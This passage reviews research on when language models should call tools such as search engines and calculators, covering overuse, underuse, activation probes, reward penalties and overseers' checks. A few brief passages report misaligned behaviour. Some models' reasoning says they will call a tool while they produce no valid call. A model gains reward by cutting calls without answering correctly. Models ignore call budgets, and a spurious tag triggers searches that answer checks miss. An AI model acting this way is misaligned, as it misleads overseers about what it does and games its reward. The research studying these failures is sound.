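The gain cannot exceed 1 − p_alone, so in this example a model that is right more than 96% of the time alone shouldn't search, however good the search engine is. A model that usually fails alone shouldn't always search either, because it may also fail with the tool, as with the date that is absent from the web. Whether a call counts as overuse also depends partly on how much a right answer is worth. If it were worth $50, the search for the familiar date would be worth a dollar and would easily pay for itself.

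### Needing a tool and benefiting from it

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured need and benefit separately for seven models. Each model did every task without a tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could choose to use. A model needed the tool if its score without it was below an acceptable level. The benefit, which the researchers call "utility", was the score with the tool minus the score without it. They compared both with the model's own view. They measured perceived need by asking the model whether it needed help, and they took a decision to call the tool as a sign that the model expected a benefit.

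In one task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. Another model checked the claims with a web search, and the score was the share of correct claims. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed help with 350 of the 500, and searching moved 154 of these (44%) into a higher score band. Among the 150 it had already described well, searching moved 48 (32%) into a lower band. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, since any group selected for high scores tends to do worse on a second test.

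Search made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate on some terms, including "Sky Blue." Without search, the model described the color with no factual errors, so it didn't lack the necessary facts. The search results were about football clubs, so with search it wrote about Coventry City instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which the tool raised its score.

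| Task and tool | Score alone | Tool every time | Own choice | Called the tool | Tool raised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing names and terms, search | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 39% |
| Real users' questions, search | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 32% | 40% |
| Short factual questions, search | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 49% | 11% |
| GSM-Hard, calculator | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 29% | 4% |
| Products of two to seven numbers, calculator | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 1% |

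On the names and terms, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but not for the right ones. It scored no higher than if it had searched for a random third of them. With perfect choices it would have scored 0.94, although that figure includes some luck because it counts the better of two answers, chosen after both were scored.

On the short factual questions, searching every time corrected 11% of the answers and must have changed about 19% from correct to incorrect. Some of the answers marked incorrect after a search may have been right. For example, one question was about who the richest billionaire in China is, and a current search result might not match an older answer key.

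GPT-5.5's overuse of the calculator was much less serious. It used the calculator on 66% of the products but needed it for only 1%. The calculator was free and did no harm, so under the decision rule the unnecessary calls waste only a little time and a few tokens.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had the opposite problem. It solved only 18% of GSM-Hard on its own, so it needed help, but it used the calculator so badly that its score fell to 2%. When it could choose, it still called the calculator on 97% of the problems.

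### Predicting need and predicting benefit

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers, similar to the correctness probes described earlier, on the activations of the six open models. One classifier predicted whether the model needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool would raise its score. The table shows each classifier's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

| Search task | Predicting need | Predicting benefit |
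|---|---|---|
| Names and terms | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Real users' questions | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Short factual questions | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The researchers conclude that classifiers can predict need from activations but can't reliably predict benefit. This makes sense because need depends only on the model and the question, while benefit also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Giving the classifier a description of the tool didn't consistently help. But the gap between the two predictions is small on two of the three tasks, and the need classifiers are far from perfect. For one model, they did no better than chance on the short factual questions.

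Using the need classifier to decide when to call usually improved scores, especially when the number of calls was limited. There were exceptions, because a model that needs help can still do worse with a tool. On GSM-Hard, Mistral's 24-billion-weight model scored 0.52 without the calculator and 0.28 when it had to use it. When it could choose, it called the calculator only 5% of the time and scored 0.51. The classifier correctly detected that the model often needed help and raised its call rate to 43%, but its score fell to 0.43.

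Models were also poor at rationing calls. Even when told the price of each call and how many calls they had left, most went over budget. When told only the price, the total budget and the number of calls so far, they had to work out the remainder themselves, and none kept their calls under control. An overseer who wants to limit spending therefore has to enforce the limit outside the model.

### Overuse and underuse

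Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted unnecessary tool calls and missed ones separately. They had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, ten times each, without tools. If a model got a question wrong at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether each model called the tool.

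| Model | Arithmetic: missed calls | Arithmetic: unnecessary calls | TruthfulQA: missed calls | TruthfulQA: unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

Models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. The direction of the error varied by model and tool. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often but searched too rarely, while Qwen3-4B called the calculator too rarely and searched too often, though to a lesser degree.

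On TruthfulQA, all four models would have made fewer mistakes about when to search if they had never searched. A model that never searches makes a mistake only when a search is necessary, which was the case for 26% to 31% of questions. On arithmetic, three of the four models would have made fewer such mistakes by never calling a tool. But this comparison counts missed and unnecessary calls equally, and a missed call that leads to a wrong answer is usually worse than an unnecessary one.

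The definition of a necessary tool is also strict. A model that is right 97% of the time has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97^10) of failing at least once in ten attempts. The search for the familiar date in the earlier example would therefore often count as necessary, even though it isn't worth doing. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. They also didn't check whether the tool would have produced the right answer.

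TruthfulQA is a doubtful test of how models handle facts they don't know, because its questions target common misconceptions. A model may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because many people have written so, even though its training text very likely also includes the correction. That would be closer to a recall failure than to a knowledge error. A search could also return the same misconception. The TruthfulQA results therefore may not apply to obscure facts that a model has never seen.

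### From internal signal to action

To find out where the decision goes wrong, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's activations. One predicted whether the model needed a tool and the other whether it would call one. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits groups of unequal size and ranges from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect prediction.

The probe detected the need for a tool more easily on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA. In a later test on Llama 3.1 70B, it scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the tested combinations of layer and token on arithmetic, but at only 40% on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that the length and size of a calculation show how hard it is, while the wording of a factual question gives few clues. This agrees with what Ashuach and colleagues found, that an outsider can predict errors in mathematics about as well as the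 model's own activations can.

The researchers compared the directions that the two probes had learned, n for need and c for calling, by their cosine similarity:

cos(n, c) = (n · c) / (‖n‖ ‖c‖)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means a change along one has no effect on the other probe's reading. The two directions were fairly similar in some middle layers, but their similarity was close to zero in the late layers at the last token, where the model predicts its next word. In the last layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, it was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA.

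The researchers then followed individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the mismatches, the need probe was right about whether the model needed a tool, but the model acted differently, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". Many of the mismatches occurred when the probe's estimated probability that the model needed a tool was close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty doesn't seem to explain the gap.

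As a remedy, they forced each model to follow the need probe on questions they hadn't used to train the probe. The last column below gives the mismatch for a model that never calls a tool, and is calculated from the full question sets.

| Model and task | Own choice | Following the probe | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
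| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The probe beat the model's own choices in every case. Its advantage over never calling a tool was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose main error on arithmetic was calling the calculator unnecessarily.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probe detects. The researchers trained it on thousands of labeled arithmetic problems, and it may pick up features, such as expression length, that the model never uses to judge its own ability. Pushing activations along the call direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, so that direction does affect whether the model calls a tool. The researchers ran no comparable test on the need direction, and they describe the evidence for it as correlational.

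Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a poor substitute for using a probe. When Cheng and colleagues first asked models for a yes or no on whether a tool was necessary, the answers had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with true need on arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B said no for every TruthfulQA question and then never searched. Asking also changed the model's decision about whether to call a tool in 18% to 49% of cases, depending on the model and task.

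Some models recognize that they need a tool but fail to call it correctly. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one but almost never produced a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the decision was sound.

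### A signal that help is needed, but not which kind

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool around the three questions introduced at the start: "Can I compute this?", "Do I know this?" and "Can I execute this reliably?". Each question has five types of single-step task at three levels of difficulty. The easiest arithmetic problems include 20 + 20, while the hardest involve multiplying numbers in the billions and trillions. The knowledge tasks range from the capital of France to the year of a fictional treaty, which a model can't know without looking it up.

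By default, the models called tools too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the six models that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task on average but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed.

The researchers' probe for unaided failures, described at the start, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models. They used its prediction to start the model's reply with either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that it needed one. This reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

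Individual models differed widely from the average. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, so their results depended less on the probe.

The probe predicts whether the model needs help, but not what kind. The benchmark gives each task a suitable tool, so the model never has to choose between a calculator and a search engine. A high score could mean that the model lacks a fact, that the numbers are too large or that the procedure is too long, so an overseer cannot choose a remedy from the score alone.

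It is also unclear whether the probe detects the same thing in all three categories. To test it on unfamiliar tasks, Sun and colleagues trained it on three of the five task types in a category and tested it on all five, including the three it had already seen. They never trained a probe on one category, such as arithmetic, and tested it on another, such as missing facts. A probe could well fail that test, since the trivia direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found did little better than chance on word problems.

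The researchers applied the full probe to six outside sets of factual questions, using one model, and its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. This suggests that part of the signal carries over to ordinary questions. But the probe was trained on all three categories, so the result doesn't show whether the categories share a signal.

A separate score for When2Tool's knowledge category, "Do I know this?", wouldn't measure missing facts alone, because two of its five task types, hashing and decoding, involve computation. A model may have memorized the MD5 hash of "hello", but to get the SHA-1 hash of "machine learning" it would probably have to carry out a long public procedure. Another task asks the model to decode NWTPYE with a Caesar cipher and gives the shift, 11. The model has to move each letter back 11 places to get CLIENT, so a wrong answer would usually be a computation error. (The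 paper misprints the answer as CIPHER.) The hardest hashing tasks use invented algorithms, so a model lacks the method and would also have to do the calculation.

The probe may also rely on surface clues, such as invented names and trillion-scale numbers, and the researchers don't claim to have ruled this out. They trained a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original, so recognizing difficulty provides much of the benefit. However, the original probe also predicted failures within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of at least 0.83, so it must detect more than the difficulty level.

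In this setting, asking the model is a reasonable alternative for overseers who can't read its activations. Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability it gave to "No" as the signal. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the probe. A graded probability seems more informative than the yes-or-no answers Cheng and colleagues collected, though the tasks and models also differed.

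### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of tool overuse, one of which is that models misjudge what they can do alone. They had models answer mathematics problems 1,024 times without tools and then offered them a Python interpreter. The number of calls hardly depended on unaided accuracy, although models that judged their own ability well would call the interpreter less on problems they usually solved. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time alone. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call on problems they almost always failed alone.

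The researchers call this misjudged "knowledge", by which they mean the ability to solve a problem unaided. Their main experiments used only mathematics and Python, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a model lacks a fact.

The other cause is training that rewards only the final answer. In the decision rule, this is the same as setting the cost C to zero, so even a small gain justifies a call. During such training, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Such training explains why a model would make calls that barely help, but not why it would make calls that lower accuracy, because those reduce the reward too. A model that makes harmful calls must also have misjudged its own ability or the tool's.

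Zeng and colleagues report such harm in leading commercial models. They divided GSM8K problems into those a model solved at least half the time without a tool and those it didn't. With the interpreter available, accuracy on the first group fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 11.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. But they used the same no-tool scores both to divide the problems and as the baseline for the tool results. The first group would probably have scored somewhat lower on a second attempt even without a tool, and the other group somewhat higher. Combining the two groups removes this problem.

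| Model | Calls per easier problem | Calls per harder problem | All problems, alone | All problems, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 36.4% | 69.7% |

The combined losses for GPT-5.2 and Gemini are smaller but not zero. Gemini called the interpreter almost equally often on easier and harder problems, and Claude Haiku called it less often on the harder ones. This supports the view that these models don't adjust their calls well to how much they need the interpreter.

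The accuracy figures are less reliable. Claude Haiku scored 36.4%, less than half the score of Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model, in the same experiment. The prompt or the way the researchers extracted answers probably caused this, rather than an inability to do school mathematics. GPT-5.2's loss of accuracy is also hard to attribute to the tool calls themselves, because it made only one call for every ten easier problems. Some of the loss may have come from the changed instructions, much as a strict format for tool calls lowered accuracy in the experiments on the tool-use tax.

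The researchers tested a remedy for each cause. To correct misjudged ability, they trained models to prefer solutions that made few tool calls over ones that made many on the same problem. This reduced calls by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model that had learned to use tools through rewards, and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and 1 point, respectively.

To correct the reward, they deducted 0.05 for each call from the reward for a right answer, which was otherwise 1, compared with −1 for a wrong answer. With this deduction, one call pays only if

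p_tool > (2 / 1.95) × p_alone

so a model that is right 90% of the time alone must expect to be right more than 92.3% of the time with the tool. The penalty reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-weight model and 60.7% in a 32-billion one, while average accuracy changed by about a point in either direction.

Both remedies mainly address overuse. A penalty on calls does not help when a model makes no call on a problem it almost always fails, and a preference for fewer calls could make this underuse worse.

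## How are models trained to decide when to call a tool?

Developers usually train models to decide when to call a tool either by showing them examples in which a call helped or by rewarding right answers and reducing the reward for extra calls. Both approaches remove many needless calls, often with little loss of accuracy. But researchers have tested most of these methods with one tool at a time, so the results rarely show whether a model has learned to judge missing facts and difficult calculations separately.

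### Toolformer

In the early calculator and code methods, people decided which tool a task needed. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead had a model, GPT-J, learn for itself where a tool helps. The model had five tools, including a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search.

1. The model reads ordinary web text and proposes calls at places where one might help.
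2. Software runs each call and records the result.
3. The researchers measure how well the model predicts the words that actually come next, with and without the result.
4. They insert the calls that helped enough into the text and train the model on it.

The third step uses the prediction loss, which is high when the model gave the actual words a low probability. If the researchers put some extra text z in front of a passage, the loss from position i onward is

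L(z) = −Σ wₖ log p(xᵢ₊ₖ | z, earlier text)

where xᵢ₊ₖ is the token k places after position i. The weights wₖ are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so only the next five tokens count. The researchers keep a call if

min[L(nothing), L(call without result)] − L(call with result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. The comparison with a call that has no result matters because a question can itself hint at what comes next.

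For example, one web page reported that the Nile "has an approximate length of" 6,853 kilometers. Just before the number, the model proposed a query for the length of the Nile, and the question-answering system returned 6,853 km. This lowered the loss by 2.08, making the next tokens about eight times as probable on average (e^2.08 ≈ 8). Another page described Venus, at 735 K, as 1.47 times hotter than an expected 499 K. The call 735 / 499 returned 1.47 and lowered the loss by 1.59. On a third page, which reported that 85 patients (23%) went to a hospital ward, the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was irrelevant to the next words, and the loss rose by 0.02.

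This filter measures something close to the gain in the decision rule, p_tool − p_alone, because a result can't help much if the model already predicts the next words well. It ignores the computation a call requires, as Schick and colleagues acknowledge. They chose τ separately for each tool, but only to get enough examples of each. With τ = 1, the filter kept 60,974 Wikipedia searches and 994 calculations.

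The trained model used suitable tools for both kinds of question. The question-answering system raised accuracy from 34.9% to 53.5% on T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, and the calculator raised it from 14.8% to 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of school math problems. However, these results are little evidence of how well the model decided when to call a tool, because the researchers started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most probable next tokens. With this rule, the model called a tool on about 98% of the examples in each set.

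When the model started a call only if the token that begins a call was the most probable one, it called a tool on 40.3% of the T-REx statements. It got 44.3% of the statements where it didn't call one right, compared with 34.9% for the whole set when tools were unavailable, so it had some ability to skip calls it didn't need. Its overall accuracy was 47.8%, lower than when it called a tool almost every time.

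### Marking the steps that need a tool

*SMART* (2025) uses supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The solutions mark which steps the model should do from its own knowledge and which need a tool. The trained models made 24% fewer tool calls and were more accurate overall.

The tasks covered mathematics, time-sensitive facts and users' unstated intentions. The results varied, and in some cases accuracy fell or the number of calls rose. Marking individual steps allows separate judgments within one problem. For example, a model can look up a price and then do an easy multiplication itself. The 24% average doesn't show how well the model makes each judgment.

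### Overruling the model's own yes or no

*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MeCo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it needs a tool, and a probe then scores the activations at that first word. The researchers built the probe by comparing the model's activations when they told it to show strong awareness of its own abilities with those when they told it to show weak awareness.

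Correct yeses tended to score higher than incorrect ones, and correct noes tended to score lower than incorrect ones. MeCo therefore has one threshold for yeses and another for noes. It changes a yes to a no if the score is too low, and a no to a yes if the score is too high.

On Metatool, a set of 1,040 requests, MeCo raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% when the prompt contained no examples. Training the model on 4,000 examples of such decisions raised it to 80.8%, and adding MeCo raised it another 1.5 points. But training lowered accuracy on some unfamiliar tasks. It fell from 80.3% to 61.0% when each request came with a description of one tool that might be irrelevant.

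For retrieval, Li and colleagues used 300 questions, half about common facts and half about recent news. With Llama 3 8B, MeCo correctly decided whether to retrieve 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own yes-or-no answer. A simpler method based only on the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" reached 75%, so MeCo's probe added almost nothing. These questions are also unusually clear cases, because every model should have learned that the Earth orbits the Sun and none can have learned news from after its training.

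The two thresholds separate yes from no but don't distinguish facts from calculations, and the study reports no separate result for arithmetic. It scores the decision but not the final answer. Cheng and colleagues object to benchmarks that label each question as needing a tool or not, because a question one model can answer may be too hard for another.

### Training on what the model gets wrong

To allow for such differences, Xu, Wang and colleagues first measured each model's ability (*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, 2025). For every training question, they sampled several answers without tools and calculated the share that was correct. They then trained the model to answer directly when this share was above a threshold and to call a tool when it was below.

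They scored the result by

utility = accuracy − α × share of questions with a call

and set α at 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for retrieval and 0.6 for a stronger reasoning model. If a tool is equally reliable on every question, a call raises utility when

p_alone < p_tool − α

In tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 99.0% of the time with the calculator and 95.8% of the time with retrieval. The model should therefore use the calculator when its own chance of being right is below 79%, but retrieve only when that chance is below about 56%. If it has a 65% chance of being right on both a sum and a fact, it should use the calculator for the sum and answer the factual question without retrieval. With a single threshold for all tools, it would make the wrong decision in one of these cases.

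The table gives accuracy for the same model, with the share of questions on which it called the tool in brackets.

| Task and tool | Never calling | Own choice | After training | Always calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, calculator | 63.0% | 90.3% (75%) | 96.7% (45%) | 99.0% |
| TriviaQA, retrieval | 62.5% | 89.5% (78%) | 91.1% (42%) | 95.8% |
| MATH, stronger model | 51.4% | 73.1% (50%) | 93.1% (56%) | 96.2% |

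Training made the model better at choosing which questions to use a tool for, with both facts and calculations. The clearest case is MATH, where accuracy rose by 20 points although the model made only slightly more tool calls.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that needs no answer key. It treats a question as known if the model's sampled answers agree. On arithmetic, this version reached only 80.1% accuracy, and its utility was lower than when the untrained model made its own choices, probably because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

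The tools in this study almost always worked, so a model that needed help nearly always benefited from calling one. Where tools are less reliable, the method would teach a model to make searches that find nothing useful. Each task also had only one tool, so the model never had to choose between a calculator and a search.

### Rewarding right answers with fewer calls

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward that depends on both the answer and the number of calls:

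R = r_correct × r_tool

Here r_correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let m be the number of calls in an attempt and n the smallest number in any correct attempt at that question so far. In simplified form,

r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is above 0

r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n is 0

where c is the maximum number of calls, 4 for search and 3 for code. If the best correct attempt used one search, another correct attempt earns 1 with one search, 0.87 with two and 0.59 with four. If some attempt succeeded with no search, a correct attempt earns 1 with none, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two.

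The researchers multiply the two parts of the reward so that a wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the model made. When they added the parts instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

Separate models were trained for search and code. For each, the table compares a 7-billion-weight model with one trained on right answers alone. Both were trained with the same learning algorithm.

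| Test and tool | Accuracy, answers only | Calls | Accuracy, new reward | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 39.9% | 1.7 | 44.4% | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA, search | 34.1% | 2.1 | 36.6% | 1.0 |
| 2Wiki, search | 34.0% | 2.5 | 31.1% | 0.9 |
| AIME 2024, code | 36.7% | 2.1 | 36.7% | 0.7 |
| AIME 2025, code | 26.7% | 2.1 | 23.3% | 0.8 |

The number of calls fell by half or more in most cases, for both search and code. The accuracy gains on the first two tests are less impressive given that another standard algorithm reached 44.9% on Natural Questions without the new reward, though it made 3.3 searches per question. The drop in accuracy on 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several articles, may mean that the model had stopped making some searches it needed. The drop on AIME 2025 amounts to one of the exam's 30 problems.

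*AdaTIR* (2026) reported that this reward consistently lowered accuracy, in one case by 14.2%, in tests with a 1.5-billion-weight model limited to one call. The original code wasn't public, so the comparison depends on a reconstruction by researchers with a competing method, which adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem.

A lucky guess can also set the target n too low. If one attempt gets the right answer without a call, n becomes 0 for that question and stays there, because the researchers carry the lowest value forward through training. A correct answer that used code once then earns a reward of only 0.81. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time alone and 90% with code. Its average reward is 0.75 without code and 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.73 with it, so training favors skipping the call even though this lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. *CARE-PO* (2026) also objects that the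 target drifts as the model changes.

### How a penalty removes needed calls

A fixed deduction for each call is simpler, but it can do more damage. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and each call subtracts λ. The last three columns below show how much calling changes the average reward in invented cases. Training encourages calls where the change is positive and suppresses them where it is negative.

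| Question | Right alone | Right with tool | Calls | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 40% | 99% | 1 | +0.54 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| Obscure date | 40% | 85% | 1 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Two linked facts | 10% | 70% | 2 | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Familiar date | 97% | 99% | 1 | −0.03 | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The smallest penalty removes only the needless search. At 0.35, the model also stops searching for the linked facts, and its accuracy on them falls from 70% to 10%. At 0.5, it stops searching for the obscure date too, but still uses the calculator. Here, the same penalty can stop searches without stopping calculator use, because search is less reliable and often takes more than one call.

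*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) deals with long tasks by allowing some extra calls without a penalty. If a task's reference solution has four calls, the model can make six before the penalty starts.

The timing of the penalty also matters. A model that is still learning to search may write such poor queries that searching raises its chance of a right answer only from 40% to 45%. Even a penalty of 0.1 would then discourage searching, and the model might never learn to search well enough to reach 85%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. *Act Wisely* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model to master the task first and reduce its calls later. It reports far fewer calls and higher accuracy on tasks that involve images.

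Some models instead need training to call tools more often. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for right answers made about one call per problem. When an earlier training stage rewarded tool use itself, the model made three to five. Yet rewarding only right answers led the model that Zeng and colleagues trained to call its tool far more often. A developer therefore has to measure both overuse and underuse before choosing a penalty.

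*ToolVision* (2026) samples sixteen answers to each question without tools, then excludes the questions the model always gets right and the hard ones where tools bring no clear benefit. This avoids a weakness in Xu and colleagues' method, which assumes that a model that needs help will benefit from it.

A reward can also score the decision whether to call a tool. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this in its reward and reports 80.8% accuracy on When2Call, a test of whether models call tools at the right time. Without that part of the reward, accuracy was 72.5%.

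### Judging need or recognizing the topic?

A model may learn to search for factual questions and write code for mathematical ones without learning when it needs either tool. To study this in *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model search and coding tools and trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding only right answers. In some runs, they put an irrelevant tag, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", before every factual question.

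The model trained with the tag searched on 0.9% of ordinary GSM8K problems and on 40.1% of the same problems when they carried the tag. Its accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so an overseer who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. When trained without tags, the model rarely searched on mathematics problems, whether or not they carried the tag. The model could therefore tell the two kinds of question apart, but a misleading label could override that ability.

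Tags that suggested code caused no comparable increase in Python calls on factual questions. The researchers think this is because the model never improved much at the mathematics task and so hadn't learned to rely on Python.

The remedy was to have another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each call was necessary, and to deduct 0.5 for each unnecessary one. Searches on tagged GSM8K problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%. But the judge considered what "a competent model" could do without the tool, not what the model in training could do. If it wrongly labels a search unnecessary when that search raises the chance of a right answer from 40% to 85%, the deduction is large enough to suppress the search, as the last column of the table above shows.

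### Should models call tools by default?

*Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, argues that an agent should call an external tool only when it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning about what it already has. In practice, the agent estimates its chance of success without tools and calls one if the estimate is below a chosen threshold. The principle also rules out answering without a tool that the agent needs.

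Apart from cost and delay, the main argument against needless calls in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* is that they hold back a model's own abilities. A model that always hands a type of problem to a tool gets no practice at solving it. This could matter during training, but a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its calls or from its own reasoning. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, penalize calls in only one, and then compare how both perform without tools. The paper's main experiments compare accuracy with tools available.

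Toolformer provides some evidence against the argument. With its tools switched off, it solved 14.8% of the ASDiv problems, compared with 9.6% for a copy of GPT-J trained on the same texts without calls. Schick and colleagues suggest that it learned some mathematics from the calls and results in its training text. However, Toolformer was trained by imitation, and a model trained by reinforcement learning may behave differently.

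The case for calling a calculator by default is strongest when errors are costly. Suppose a wrong drug dose costs $10,000 on average and a calculator call costs a tenth of a cent. If a model is right 99.9% of the time alone and 99.99% with the calculator, each call saves about $9 on average. Yet most people would say the model can do the task reliably without the calculator. Wang and colleagues let developers raise the threshold when mistakes are serious, which narrows the disagreement, but a threshold on unaided success still doesn't account for how much the tool would help. Their rule also depends on the model's estimate of its own ability, which is often wrong. Calling a calculator by default doesn't require that estimate.

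The two sides mostly agree about missing facts. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can see only one face of a Rubik's Cube. The agent can't work out the hidden faces by reasoning about the visible one, so it has to turn the cube before it chooses a move. The dispute is mostly about calculations a model can usually do and facts it can usually recall. For those, calling a calculator by default adds little overhead and is usually safe, but searching by default can do harm, as it did for GPT-5.5 on short factual questions.

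A tool call can also be worthwhile when the model would have been right without it, because the call leaves a record. An overseer can rerun a calculation or open a cited page, but can't inspect a sum the model did internally. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes software that extends this to coding agents. The agent must state the type and purpose of each command before running it. The software then compares the files before and after the command, and records any mismatch with the agent's statement.

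*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that passing a claim through a tool doesn't in itself make the claim better supported. A calculator's record can show that the arithmetic is right, but the overseer still has to check where the model got the numbers.

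## Can an overseer tell the two kinds of error apart and choose the right check?

An overseer can usually tell a wrong fact from a wrong calculation by checking the facts and the calculations separately. Asking a model to name the kind of error is much less reliable, even when the model can read the whole solution. The right check also depends on what the overseer lacks. For example, a search is little help to an overseer who can't follow a calculation, and a calculator can't correct a wrong date.

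### Models as checkers

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert one error, of one of nine types, into each of a set of correct solutions to math problems. Six models, all now long out of date, then had to say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error and correct the answer.

Calculation errors were the hardest type. Averaged over the models and tasks, accuracy was 26.3% on calculation errors and 45.6% on "hallucinations", invented statements that contradicted the question. GPT-4 was better overall but had the same weakness, with 60.6% on calculation errors and 86.0% on hallucinations. Part of the difficulty was detecting the error. When asked only whether a solution contained an error, the models detected 35.0% of calculation errors, compared with 53.2% of errors of all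 types. A model can check an invented statement against the question, but a wrong product looks much like a right one.

The models also mislabeled many other errors as calculation errors. On solutions based on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 used this label 890 times and was right 119 times. It gave the label 145 times to solutions with a wrong operation and 132 times to solutions with a missing step, which are both method errors. An overseer who relied on these labels would have rechecked arithmetic that was mostly right.

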